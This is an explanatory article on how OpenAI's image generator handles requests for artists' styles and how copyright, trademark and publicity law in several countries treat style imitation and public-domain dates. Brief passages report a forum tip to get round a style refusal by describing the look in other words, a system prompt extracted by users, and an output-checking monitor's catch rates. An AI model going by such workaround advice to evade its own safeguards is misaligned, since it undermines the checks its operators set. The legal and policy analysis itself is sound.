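OpenAI released its new image generator in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Within about a day, users were making family photographs and historical pictures look like stills from the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also changed his X profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait of himself. The Verge's report on the episode (2025) mentioned OpenAI's promise to refuse requests for the styles of living artists and noted that Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder and most famous director, was still alive.

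Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* quotes OpenAI as saying that it still prevented imitation of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles". This reversed the 2024 system prompt, which had treated studios the same way as artists.

One argument for the distinction is that a Ghibli film is the work of many animators, and no single person can claim all of its look. Fans have also long drawn themselves into the worlds of their favourite studios. But Miyazaki's drawing shaped that look more than anyone else's, and a user whose request for his style was refused could type "Studio Ghibli" and probably get much the same picture. The exception therefore left artists whose style the public knew by a company's name, including Ghibli's living animators, with less protection than a freelance illustrator such as Rutkowski.

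ChatGPT also applied this rule unevenly. In The Decoder's tests for *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some Ghibli requests produced a copyright warning and others produced the picture. The Decoder first reported that OpenAI had disabled the style, then added that the warnings might come from the language model's own behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction. When Axios tried *The Simpsons*, ChatGPT refused once, saying the series was a copyrighted and trademarked property, but otherwise turned people into Simpsons characters.

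Most of the refusals Axios encountered, across all kinds of requests, came after ChatGPT had drawn much of the picture. This fits OpenAI's account of a monitor that checks the output before the user receives it, using a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. Such a monitor could in principle recognise a style even if nothing in the prompt indicated it, although the addendum does not describe this use.

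Axios also got pictures in the styles of Keith Haring, who died in 1990, and LeRoy Neiman, who died in 2012. The 1912 rule would have excluded both, so OpenAI had either dropped it by then or stopped enforcing it. But users reported refusals for living artists. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, someone had asked for a picture in the style of the photographer Alex Webb. A post there attributed the refusal to Webb being alive and advised describing the look with adjectives and photography terms. Another forum user, in *OpenAI's Image Generation Is Becoming Useless*, could not get a big-eyed kitten in the style of the comics artist Frank Miller.

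The new generator also accepted pictures as input. A user could upload one of Webb's photographs and ask for a harbour that looked like it without typing a name, so a blocklist would have nothing to match. The safeguards would then depend on a model recognising the photograph or its style.

### What OpenAI's 2026 documents contain

OpenAI released two new versions of its image generator in 2026, and neither system card mentions artists' styles. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, describes checks on the prompt, on anything that enters the image model, and on the finished picture. In a test with prompts designed to break the rules, the system generated 685 pictures that violated policy. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the picture check caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%.

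For style imitation the order might well be reversed, since it is easier to find a name in a prompt than to identify a style in a picture. The published tests can't settle this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, breaks its results down by category, including sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm and politics. Its catch-all category includes religious figures and compromising pictures of real people but doesn't mention artists or copyright.

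OpenAI may still have the living-artist rule even though neither card mentions it. Both cards focus on what has changed, and OpenAI says the safeguards in each version have the same foundations as those in the previous one.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to infringe other people's intellectual property but do not mention artists or styles. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) had an equally general rule. Because copyright does not protect a style by itself, a ban on infringement does not ban style imitation. The March 2025 version is still the clearest written form of the living-artist rule, and these later documents neither repeat nor withdraw it.

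The general terms may still matter to someone who works around a refusal. OpenAI promises in its *Service terms* (2026) to cover business and API customers against intellectual property claims over output, unless the customer ignored the company's safety features or restrictions, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. The usage policies also prohibit "circumventing our safeguards". If a design agency asks for a living illustrator's style, is refused and then describes the style in detail, it might have to argue about whether it ignored a restriction, even though ChatGPT itself has offered descriptions as the alternative.

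OpenAI can also change such rules without announcing them, as it did for writing in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), an audit of five chatbots published on 15 July found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but would imitate dead ones. By 27 July it was refusing to imitate dead authors too. It told one tester that Agatha Christie's works were still under copyright, and The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had extended the restriction from living authors to all authors still in copyright. That rule would not explain why ChatGPT also avoided imitating Charles Dickens, who died in 1870.

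ChatGPT offered a substitute much like the one for pictures. When asked for John Steinbeck's style, it wrote a Depression-era story built on broader qualities such as "stark naturalism" and "economic hardship", according to *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026). Hajdari added that users might still get the style by describing it without the author's name. These changes show that a rule can change within two weeks while the published policies stay the same, but they concern text and don't show what the image generator does with a painter's name.

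### Adobe, Microsoft and Midjourney

Adobe has a stricter written rule for generated pictures that people submit to Adobe Stock, its stock image marketplace. *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars artists' names from prompts, titles and keywords. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of", "inspired by" and "in the tradition of". Its examples include the street artist Banksy, the painter Yayoi Kusama and the glass artist Dale Chihuly.

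The policy has no cut-off date and no exception for dead artists, so as written it excludes Van Gogh along with Rutkowski. Nobody has to work out whether an artist is alive or when they last painted. Photographs and illustrations that refer to an artist can qualify as editorial content, but generated pictures cannot. The policy also keeps artists' names off the listings, so a buyer who searches for Kusama should not find generated imitations of her work.

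Adobe can check titles and keywords directly, but it can't easily check the prompt if the contributor made the picture with another company's model. Enforcement then depends largely on the contributor's honesty. For example, a contributor could type Kusama's name into another service, leave it out of the listing and submit the result. This would break the rule, but little in the submission would reveal it.

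Adobe restricts Firefly, its image generator, differently, by training it only on pictures the company has a licence to use. Axios placed Firefly at one end of a range and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, at the other, with few guardrails. Training on licensed pictures makes the model less likely to have learned an unwilling artist's style from the artist's own work. It does not by itself stop a user from typing the artist's name, and a licensed collection may contain other people's imitations of that artist.

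Microsoft's Bing drew in Jim Lee's style at a time when ChatGPT refused. In the July 2026 audit of writing, Microsoft's Copilot imitated living authors but added caveats about originality, while Google's Gemini imitated them without caveats. The Next Web took the differences between the five chatbots as a sign of company policy, since all of the models were capable of the task.

Kapwing counted Midjourney prompts with Rutkowski's name and found that users have named living artists on a large scale. The count does not measure how many of those prompts produced a picture, but people would probably not keep typing a name that the service always refused.

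## What the law protects when a style is imitated

Adobe Stock rejects generated pictures labelled "in the style of Yayoi Kusama", but copyright law would rarely require it to do so. An artist who objects to an imitation can try to show that it takes too much from a particular picture, or that somebody has misused the artist's name or identity. The second kind of claim falls mostly outside copyright law.

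### Why style is usually free

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act codifies the idea–expression distinction, and American judges usually treat style as one of the things the section excludes from protection. In 2020 a federal court in Michigan rejected a plaintiff's claim to own the copyright in the anime style. Sobel (2024) cites the case in *Elements of Style* as an example of a generic style that nobody can own.

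One person's style is a harder case than a whole genre, but copyright usually doesn't protect it either. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, published in July 2024, quotes the law professor Pamela Samuelson and her colleagues, who think that a style visible only across several works is far too abstract to protect. It also cites the copyright treatise by William Patry, who argues that if an artist claims a style apart from any particular work, nobody can tell how far the claim extends. If Greg Rutkowski could claim his style, for example, other fantasy painters would not know which features of his pictures they had to avoid, or in what combination.

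The rule also protects artists from whoever owns the copyright in their earlier work. In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), a wildlife painter had assigned the copyright in a painting of a cardinal and later painted a similar one. A federal appeals court found no infringement, reasoning that realistic bird paintings are bound to resemble each other, so the copyright in any one of them is weak. Illustrators often sign over their rights to clients, and if those rights included style, a games publisher could stop a former freelancer from working in their usual style.

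### The poster for *Moscow on the Hudson*

The American case that comes closest to protecting a style concerns a Saul Steinberg drawing that ran on the cover of *The New Yorker* in March 1976. *Steinberg Illustrations* (Fisher, 2014) lists it as *View of the World from 9th Avenue*. The drawing is a joke about how New Yorkers see the world. A few blocks of Manhattan fill the lower half in detail. Beyond the Hudson River, the rest of the United States is a small green patch with a few place names, and China, Japan and Russia are flat shapes on the horizon.

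Eight years later Columbia Pictures advertised its comedy *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster showing a view east instead of west. It had the film's three main characters in front of several detailed Manhattan blocks, then the Atlantic, three European capitals and Moscow. Columbia's art director had bought Steinberg's poster and hung it in his office. He told the artist he hired to use it to make the new poster look more recognisably like New York, and the artist admitted using the facade of one of Steinberg's buildings.

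Judge Louis Stanton (1987), in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, decided for Steinberg without a trial. Because Columbia had plainly seen the drawing, the main question was substantial similarity: would an average lay observer recognise the poster as taken from the drawing? Stanton compared them feature by feature:

- Both looked down a wide two-way street that crossed two avenues before reaching a river. Most cross streets in New York are one-way, so this was a choice.
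- Steinberg had invented his buildings, yet many of their windows, ornaments and shapes reappeared in the poster.
- The poster repeated the positions and sizes of his shadows and streetlights, including their mistakes.
- Both had a thin band of blue wash for the sky and a red strip for the horizon.
- The poster's street names were in his spiky, childlike capitals, a kind of lettering associated with New York only through his drawing.

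Columbia argued that any drawing of New York would include buildings, cars and water towers. Stanton agreed, but answered that Steinberg's complaint was that Columbia had copied the way he drew them. Columbia also argued that the poster was a parody. Stanton rejected this because the poster made no joke about the drawing and only borrowed from it to sell an unrelated film.

Stanton wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'" and that the stylistic relationship between the posters was therefore significant. But Steinberg does not seem to have owned his sketchy, whimsical manner, because in the same opinion Stanton found no evidence that the many other posters applying Steinberg's idea to other cities infringed. He wrote that they at most derived from that idea and that none was a close copy of the drawing.

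Many generated pictures are more like those pictures of other cities than like Columbia's poster. If a model draws Lisbon in sketchy lines, with spiky lettering and a shrunken world beyond the Tagus, Steinberg's estate would have trouble finding a copied street or building. But if the model also draws the facades he invented and his misplaced shadows, the estate would have a case much like the one Steinberg won.

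### Sobel's argument that some styles are protected

Benjamin Sobel, a researcher at Cornell Tech, thinks the slogan "you can't copyright style" is either meaningless or wrong. "Style" can refer to a genre, to what one artist's works have in common, or to the look of a single picture. Nobody owns a genre, but the look of a single picture may consist largely of the choices that copyright exists to protect. Sobel says he is describing current law, and he does not argue that artists should have more control.

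Sobel's argument starts from the settled rule that copyright can protect a combination of elements that are each free to use. In 2000, for instance, an appeals court upheld an infringement verdict based on five musical elements, none protectable by itself. Sobel defines style as the combined effect of many such choices. Anyone may use watercolour, a high viewpoint or a red horizon, but Steinberg's particular combination of perspective, line, colour and lettering was his. Sobel reads Stanton's opinion as support for this view, and for single pictures he seems to be right.

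Judges have difficulty applying the rule to pictures, which are harder to break into parts than a novel with its plot, characters and dialogue. In a 2005 case about photographs, Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that the line between idea and expression becomes meaningless for visual art, because an artist's idea includes depicting the subject in a particular way. The main American tests for substantial similarity have one stage that analyzes the works, where expert evidence is allowed, and another that depends on how ordinary viewers respond. *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (Lemley, 2024) argues that generative AI puts considerable strain on both the idea–expression distinction and the similarity test. Diffusion models add to the difficulty because they produce resemblances that viewers notice but can't easily explain.

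The case of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert shows how uncertain those resemblances can be. In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her pictures and released the model. Sobel saw meaningful similarities between its output and her work. Mengert recognised some brush textures, colours and shapes, but said the characters reflected decisions she would not have made and that the model was not really mimicking her style. A court would ask how ordinary viewers respond, so it might find a resemblance where the artist does not.

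American courts usually refuse to let an artist compare an imitation with a whole body of work. The painter Maya Hayuk sued Starbucks over advertisements with bright, overlapping shapes like those in several of her paintings. She had earlier turned down an approach from the company's advertising agency. In 2016 a New York court dismissed her claim, holding that she had to show similarity to a particular painting and that her broader argument amounted to saying Starbucks had copied her style or ideas.

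Sobel replies that courts combine works when it suits them. They have protected James Bond and the Batmobile by looking at traits that recur across many films or comics. In a case about a *Seinfeld* quiz book, an appeals court added up what the publisher had taken from 84 episodes instead of judging each episode separately. No appeals court has set a binding precedent that an artist can never rely on a group of pictures in the same way.

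Sobel imagines a painter who has made 500 portraits. A user asks a model for a portrait in her style, and the result is not substantially similar to any of the 500. Sobel accepts that this does not infringe. But if the painter had also published all 500 in a book, and the user asked for page 501 and got the same picture, a jury could compare it with the book as a whole and find infringement. Sobel concludes that requiring a match with one "work" gives too much importance to how the artist packaged the pictures.

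The example works only because Sobel assumes that a jury could find the new portrait substantially similar to the book, which is the point in dispute. Copyright in a collection also doesn't normally create new rights in the older works it contains, so binding 500 existing paintings together should not make their shared style protectable. His variant in which the painter first publishes the paintings in one book is harder to dismiss. But the *Seinfeld* episodes and the Bond films also share characters and fictional events, while a painter's portraits may share only a style. Sobel has shown that the usual rule has exceptions, but an illustrator who sued over style alone would probably still lose.

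### What the artist's name adds

A user can get much the same picture of a harbour by typing "Greg Rutkowski" or by describing mist, warm light and painterly fantasy. Leaving out his name does not make the picture lawful if it copies one of his paintings. If the picture copies none of them, he may still have a claim based on the use of his name.

An artist's name in a prompt can serve as evidence even if nobody else sees it. In Steinberg's case, the art director's admissions left no doubt that Columbia had used the drawing. A saved prompt naming Rutkowski likewise shows what the user was aiming for. Stanton added that proof of access somewhat lowers the similarity an artist has to show. The federal appeals court covering California abandoned that rule in 2020, so there a name helps to prove copying but doesn't reduce the similarity required.

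The risk grows when the name reaches the public. Under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, a person can sue for false endorsement over a commercial use of a name that is likely to mislead people about who made, sponsored or approved a product. Somebody who types Rutkowski's name to make a birthday card for a friend has probably misled nobody, but a shop that sells the same picture as "a new Greg Rutkowski dragon" may have misled buyers. Because the claim depends on likely confusion, labelling the picture "inspired by Greg Rutkowski, made with AI, not approved by him" carries less risk than using his name alone. Describing it as misty digital fantasy art does not refer to him.

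Steinberg offered evidence of a similar harm, that the poster had injured his reputation because people believed he had lent his work to a commercial film. Stanton considered this under fair use, as an effect on the drawing's value. An illustrator who can't identify a copied picture may have to make the same complaint under trademark law or a law protecting identity.

Trade dress, another trademark claim, can protect a product's overall look, even without a name, if buyers associate that look with one source. In 1992 a federal court in New York issued a preliminary order on that basis against a seller of pictures in the distinctive style of a series called "Women in Cafés". Sobel also cites a 1998 decision from Georgia that reached the opposite result, so these cases are weak support for a general right. Widespread imitation may make such a claim harder to prove, since buyers who have seen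 thousands of pictures like Rutkowski's may no longer associate the look with him.

The right of publicity, which comes from state law in the United States, lets people control some commercial uses of their identity, mainly their names, faces and voices. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler used a related claim against Ford over a commercial that imitated her voice, although a voice has no copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office found that no state publicity statute explicitly mentions style, but that a style closely identified with one performer may qualify for protection. A federal court in Texas has treated a musician's performing style as part of his persona. A federal court in New York read that state's statute more narrowly, as not covering performing style.

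These cases are about performers, and a painting style is less closely tied to the person than a voice is. A painter's name is a much easier basis for a publicity claim than their style. Even against a claim based on the name, the user may argue that the picture is free speech. US courts apply at least five tests to that argument and have reached conflicting results on similar facts.

Moral rights are an author's personal rights over how others credit or alter a work. In the United States, the Visual Artists Rights Act lets artists stop the use of their names on works of visual art they did not make. But it covers only originals and small signed editions of certain works, so it probably doesn't apply to an image file on a website.

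OpenAI's former procedure of replacing an artist's name with a description fits these distinctions fairly well. It removes the word most likely to support an identity claim, but the new picture could still copy existing work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Microsoft told living artists in July 2024 that they could ask its image service to limit pictures associated with their names.

### Whether Congress should protect style

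The Copyright Office considered a right over style in its work on digital replicas, which are realistic but false depictions of a person in pictures, video or sound. It recommended a new federal right against distributing such replicas without permission. This right would protect everyone, famous or not, but only during their lifetimes. People could license their faces and voices for limited periods but not sell the right outright.

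Many artists and authors wanted protection for style too. They argued that a human imitator needs time and skill, while a model can supply almost unlimited imitations. One anonymous artist told the Office that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American painter Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her work. The artist said McKernan and others in her position were competing with distorted versions of themselves.

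The Office took these harms seriously and thought artists should have remedies, but did not recommend that the new right cover style. Copyright already applies when output copies protected parts of a work, and training a model on an artist's pictures to imitate them might support a separate claim. Trademark, unfair competition and publicity law could deal with some deceptive uses. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had told the Office that mimicking a creator's style could be an unfair or deceptive practice, especially if it misled consumers or exploited the creator's reputation. The Office said it might reconsider if existing law proved inadequate.

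Those remedies do not cover every case. Suppose a company generates 500 book covers in one illustrator's style without copying any particular picture, using the illustrator's name or misleading buyers about who made the covers. The illustrator may lose commissions and still have no strong claim under the laws the Office listed.

Adobe's proposed Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR Act, could cover this case. It would let artists sue people who intentionally use AI tools to imitate their unique personal style or likeness for commercial gain. Artists couldn't use it to sue over the birthday card, which isn't commercial, or to sue a designer who arrived at a similar look by accident. It also wouldn't apply to a painter who imitated the same illustrator by hand, even if the result was identical and the illustrator lost the same commission.

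Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed any legal protection for style. Google argued that such a law would shrink the common stock of styles that artists draw on. The foundation warned against restricting speech on the basis of something as elusive as style. Adobe's limits partly answer these objections, since most people who borrow a style would not be using AI to sell an intentional imitation. But a court would still have to define the style it was protecting, by deciding which parts of Rutkowski's style are uniquely his and which are common to fantasy painting.

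A right based on names would avoid that problem. A judge can tell whether a seller used an artist's name far more easily than whether a picture copied the artist's style. The Authors Guild asked for a ban on using an author's name in connection with AI-generated material without permission, and the Directors Guild of America wanted moral rights against false credits. Either approach would help more with the misleading search results that troubled Rutkowski than with the 500 uncredited covers.

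### Pastiche in the European Union

EU law has an exception for pastiche that lets people use protected parts of a work without permission, and in 2026 the courts explained what it covers. The dispute began in 1997, when the German producer Moses Pelham and his colleagues looped a two-second rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track *Metall auf Metall* under a song by Sabrina Setlur, as Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* recounts. Kraftwerk sued in 1999.

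On 14 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pastiche must evoke existing works while being noticeably different from them. It must also use some of their protected elements to engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with those works. The court said this dialogue may be a tribute, humour, criticism or "an overt stylistic imitation". The user's intention is irrelevant if someone familiar with the earlier work would recognise the pastiche.

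Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this test on 3 September and allowed the sample (Klassen-Rock, 2026, *Metall auf Metall*). Pelham did not win on every point. The use counts as pastiche only from 7 June 2021, when Germany's pastiche exception took effect (Hayes, 2026, *BGH erlaubt Kraftwerk-Sampling als Pastiche seit 7. Juni 2021*).

The mention of stylistic imitation does not mean that EU copyright now covers style. The exception is needed only if the new work has taken something protected, as IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) points out. A picture of a harbour that shares only a painter's general manner needs no exception. However, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, the court's adviser in the case, had noted that closely imitating the style of a single work may take elements that are original in combination. This is close to Sobel's argument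 about single pictures and to what happened to Steinberg.

The lawyer Andres Guadamuz thinks the ruling could protect many generated pictures. His example, in TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche*, is a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt, which would recall Klimt's gold leaf and ornament without matching any one painting. Klimt's copyright has expired, so that picture needs no exception, but the same reasoning could apply to a living painter. *From Sampling to Generative AI* also describes potentially far-reaching implications for AI output.

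The requirement of recognisable dialogue may exclude more than Guadamuz suggests. The court ruled out concealed imitation and plagiarism, and IPKat stresses that the exception does not cover every creative reuse. A picture that openly places one of Rutkowski's dragons in a supermarket might qualify, but a publisher's cover that copies the dragon's pose and setting and is meant to hide the borrowing probably would not.

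Crediting Rutkowski makes an imitation more open, which may support a claim that it is a pastiche, but putting his name on the product without explanation may also suggest that he made or approved it. A caption that identifies him as the source and says he was not involved is the safest way to address both concerns, though the picture must still pass the rest of the pastiche test.

### Japan, Britain and Denmark

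Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs likewise treats style as an idea in its 2024 guidance on AI and copyright, so a picture that shares only a style does not infringe. Infringement requires both similar creative expression and reliance on the earlier work. The guidance goes further on fine-tuning than American case law does. Japanese law generally permits copying for data analysis if the purpose isn't to enjoy the expression in the works. The agency warned that this permission may not apply when someone fine-tunes a model on a small set of one artist's pictures to reproduce creative expression that those pictures share.

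The guidance also recognised that such pictures may share protected expression as well as a style, which is close to Sobel's more disputed claim about groups of works. A model fine-tuned on 32 illustrations, like the one based on Mengert's work, is the sort of case it addresses. The guidance does not bind Japanese courts.

British copyright law also doesn't protect style, and it has its own exception for pastiche, though the user must show that the use is fair. British courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings such as *Pelham*. Artists have a clearer remedy for false credit in Britain than in the United States. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to have an artistic work falsely attributed to them, so Rutkowski could object to a British website that presented a generated dragon as his. An artist with an established reputation can also sue for passing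 off if a seller misleads customers and causes damage. Neither claim would stop a picture that resembled his work but didn't suggest that he had made or approved it.

The Danish government's 2025 AI proposal concerned realistic digital imitations of people's appearance and voices, and of artists' performances. That description would cover a fake video of Rutkowski at his easel, but not a generated painting of a dragon in his style.

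## Copyright terms by country and the 100-year and 1912 cut-offs

OpenAI's date rules seem intended to track the public domain, since they allowed Van Gogh's name and replaced Picasso's. Copyright terms vary by country and usually run from the artist's death or the work's publication. OpenAI counted from the artist's last work instead, so its rules often give a different result from copyright law.

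### Counting from the artist's death

Most countries protect a work for the artist's lifetime and a fixed number of years afterwards. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires at least 50 years (IPPT, *Article 7*). The European Union's *Directive 2006/116/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) sets the term at 70 years. Its preamble says the 50-year term was meant to cover the author and two generations of descendants, but had become too short because people were living longer.

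Terms run to the end of the calendar year. Fernand Léger, Nicolas de Staël and Maurice Utrillo died in different months of 1955, but their work became free in life-plus-70 countries on the same day, 1 January 2026, as The Art Newspaper (2026) explained. If D is the year of death and Y the current year, the test is:

free to copy if D < Y − 70

The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2026?* lists Britain, Russia and most of the EU and South America as life-plus-70 countries. New Zealand and most of Africa and Asia use life plus 50, so work by people who died in 1975 entered the public domain there in 2026.

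Mexico's copyright term is life plus 100 years. Legislators set it in 2003, according to the 2012 text of the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Federal del Derecho de Autor* (1996) and the English translation from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Mexico has amended the statute since 2012, most recently in May 2026.

### Counting from publication in the United States

American law counts from death only for newer works. The statute, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, gives works created since 1978 the artist's life plus 70 years. Older published works that are still in copyright generally have 95 years from publication. Tucker (2025), in *Lifecycle of Copyright*, announced for the Copyright Office that works published in 1930 would enter the public domain in 2026. If P is the year of publication, the test for these works is:

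free to copy if P < Y − 95

For a painting, P can be hard to establish. A canvas that stayed in the studio was not published, even if the artist signed and dated it. LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025) says publication generally meant exhibiting a work without restrictions on copying, offering it for sale to the public, or letting a magazine or catalogue circulate it. Stephens, in *Frida Kahlo, Diego Rivera and the Public Domain in Mexico*, says display alone is not publication. If a painting hung in a public gallery in 1930 but did not appear in print until 1960, it may already be out of copyright on LLRX's account, but on Stephens's it could stay in copyright until the end of 2055.

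US copyright expiry dates for Piet Mondrian's paintings vary widely. The Mondrian/Holtzman Trust's *Reproduction rights and Mondrian* says 45% of his images from 1911 to 1944 have US expiry dates between 2019 and 2061. The 2061 date implies that a work was first published in the mid-1960s, about two decades after he died in 1944. One of his 1930 compositions entered the US public domain in 2026, and Hyperallergic's *Celebrate Public Domain Day with Betty Boop and Piet Mondrian* used it to illustrate the blurred line between making a work and publishing it.

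In the United States, works still unpublished at the start of 1978 are generally protected for the author's life plus 70 years, but if they were published between 1978 and the end of 2002, copyright lasts at least until the end of 2047. A sketch by Claude Monet first published in a 1990 catalogue could still be in copyright there 100 years after his death.

The artist's lifespan doesn't affect the copyright term of a work made for hire, which belongs to an employer or, in some cases, to a client who commissioned it. US copyright in such a work lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. If a games company owns one of Greg Rutkowski's illustrations as a work made for hire, the US copyright will expire on the same date however long he lives.

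### The rule of the shorter term

A foreign work may get less than the full local term. Under the rule of the shorter term in the European Union directive, if a work comes from outside the EU and its author is not an EU national, its EU protection ends when protection ends in the country of origin, and never later than the EU's own term. For a New Zealand painter who died in 1960 and published only at home, copyright ended at the end of 2010 in both New Zealand and the EU, 20 years earlier than for a French painter who died in the same year.

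The rule can apply to American art too. Edward Hopper died in 1967, so the EU would normally protect his work until the end of 2037. But the Graphic Artists Guild's *Thousands of Copyrighted Works Enter the Public Domain* (2020) lists his *New York Pavements* among the works that entered the public domain in the United States that year. If the United States is the painting's country of origin, its EU copyright generally expired at the same time. However, the directive lets member states keep longer terms they already granted in 1993, for example under older treaties.

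The United States applies its own 95-year term to many foreign works. According to UCC's academic library guide *Some reasons works may be in the public domain*, this covers works published only abroad between 1926 and 1977 without American formalities, provided they were still in copyright in their home country on 1 January 1996. A Mondrian can therefore be out of copyright in Amsterdam but protected in New York. Protection can also end first in the United States. The Graphic Artists Guild lists Henri Matisse's *Landscape viewed from a Window* as free there from 2020, five years before his work became free in France.

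Within the EU, Spain keeps an 80-year term from an 1879 law for authors who died before 7 December 1987. The National Law Review's *Spanish Supreme Court Holds GK Chesterton Works Not Part of Public Domain* describes a publisher that lost a case over this term. Under the same term, Matisse's work may remain in copyright in Spain until the end of 2034.

Copyright can also return after it has expired. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Happy Public Domain Day*, Mondrian's work first entered the public domain in the Netherlands in 1995, 50 years after his death. The EU then applied its longer term to anything still protected in at least one member state on 1 July 1995, so his paintings returned to copyright in the Netherlands until 2015.

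### OpenAI's rules in the same form

If L is the year of an artist's last work, OpenAI's two date rules are:

100-year rule: name allowed if L < Y − 100

1912 rule: name allowed if L < 1912

For artists exactly on the boundary, applying the 100-year rule requires the month as well as the year. The 1912 rule barred artists whose latest work came "after 1912" and allowed those whose latest work came "prior to 1912", so it did not cover artists whose latest work came in 1912 itself. Edgar Degas is an example, since he is usually thought to have stopped working in about that year.

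For an artist who worked until death, L equals D. The 100-year rule then matches Mexico's life-plus-100 term and allows the artist's name 30 years later than a life-plus-70 term would. If the artist died between 70 and 100 years ago, their work is out of copyright in most of Europe, but the rule still doesn't allow their name.

That mismatch grows under the 1912 rule, because another year's artists come out of copyright each January while the cut-off stays fixed. In 2024 the mismatch covered artists who worked until they died in any of the 41 years from 1913 to 1953. By 2026 it would have covered 43 years.

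The date rules could also allow an artist's name before copyright in the work had expired. For example, if a French painter stopped painting in 1910 and died in 1960, both rules would have let ChatGPT use the painter's name, although copyright in the paintings lasts in France until the end of 2030.

Unlike OpenAI's system prompt, American law has a procedure for cases where nobody knows when an artist died. Once 95 years have passed since publication, or 120 since creation if that comes first, anyone can ask the U.S. Copyright Office for a certified report on its records. If the records contain nothing to suggest that the artist is alive or died less than 70 years ago, the person may presume that the artist has been dead for at least 70 years.

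### Ten artists under the rules

The table gives each artist's copyright position in 2026 and applies each OpenAI rule as of the date shown. The nine dead artists all worked until within about a year of their deaths. "Mixed" means works published before 1931 are free of copyright in the United States but many later ones are not. "Free" in that column ignores the occasional work first published long after the artist died.

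| Artist | Died | Last work | Life-plus-70 country | United States | 100-year rule, October 2023 | 1912 rule, February 2024 | Living-artist rule, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goya | 1828 | about 1828 | Free | Free | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Van Gogh | 1890 | 1890 | Free | Free | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Klimt | 1918 | 1918 | Free since 1989 | Free | Allowed | Replaced | Allowed |
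| Monet | 1926 | 1926 | Free since 1997 | Free | Replaced | Replaced | Allowed |
| Mondrian | 1944 | 1944 | Free since 2015 | Mixed | Replaced | Replaced | Allowed |
| Matisse | 1954 | 1954 | Free since 2025 | Mixed | Replaced | Replaced | Allowed |
| Kahlo | 1954 | 1954 | Free since 2025 | Mixed | Replaced | Replaced | Allowed |
| Picasso | 1973 | about 1972 | Protected to end of 2043 | Mixed | Replaced | Replaced | Allowed |
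| Basquiat | 1988 | 1988 | Protected to end of 2058 | Protected to end of 2058 | Replaced | Replaced | Allowed |
| Rutkowski | Living | Still working | Protected | Protected | Replaced | Replaced | Refused |

Adobe Stock's rule would exclude all ten names from generated pictures.

Monet shows the mismatch between the cut-offs and copyright terms most clearly. In October 2023 his last work was 97 years old, so ChatGPT was supposed to replace his name, even though his paintings had been out of copyright in most of Europe since 1997. If OpenAI had kept the 100-year rule, ChatGPT could have used his name from about the end of 2026, but the 1912 rule would have excluded him permanently.

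OpenAI replaced Gustav Klimt with Goya as a permitted example, although Klimt's copyright status had not changed. His copyright had expired 35 years earlier in life-plus-70 countries.

Both versions of the prompt listed Frida Kahlo as an example of a barred artist. This matched European copyright in 2023 and 2024, when her work was still protected in life-plus-70 countries. It stopped matching on 1 January 2025, when that protection ended. Scala Archives, a picture library, included her and Matisse in its list of newly free artists. In the United States, a Kahlo painting published in 1940 stays in copyright until 1 January 2036, according to Stephens.

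Kahlo's copyright status in Mexico is less clear. If the country's life-plus-100 term applies to her, her work is protected there until the end of 2054. But the article setting the term does not settle whether the 2003 amendment covers an artist who had died almost half a century earlier. Even if it does, her copyright in the EU would not last longer, because the rule of the shorter term can only reduce the European term.

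Mexican law also lets an author's heirs object when someone falsely attributes a work to the author. This is a moral right, and moral rights never expire under the text of the law published by WIPO. A Mexican shop selling a generated self-portrait as a real Kahlo could therefore face a complaint long after the copyright in her paintings expires.

The living-artist rule, by contrast, ends sooner than copyright. Its protection stops when the artist dies, which is when the 70-year copyright count starts. Under this rule, ChatGPT could imitate Basquiat more than 30 years before his paintings enter the public domain.

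### Why 1912?

OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it chose 1912, so any explanation is conjecture. The same wording appears in the prompt that Conitzer and Leben recorded and in a copy that p4sc4l posted in *Asking ChatGPT 4 about its system*, so the year was probably not an error in one user's extraction.

The drafters were thinking about copyright, since the 2024 prompt also told ChatGPT not to name or describe "copyrighted characters" or discuss copyright policies. Conitzer and Leben thought the new instructions were more focused on keeping OpenAI out of legal trouble, given the copyright cases against it, but they did not discuss the choice of year.

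None of the usual terms produces 1912. In February 2024, the most recent year from which works or artists were free was:

- 1973 for deaths in life-plus-50 countries
- 1953 for deaths in life-plus-70 countries
- 1928 for publication in the United States
- 1923 for deaths under Mexico's life-plus-100 term

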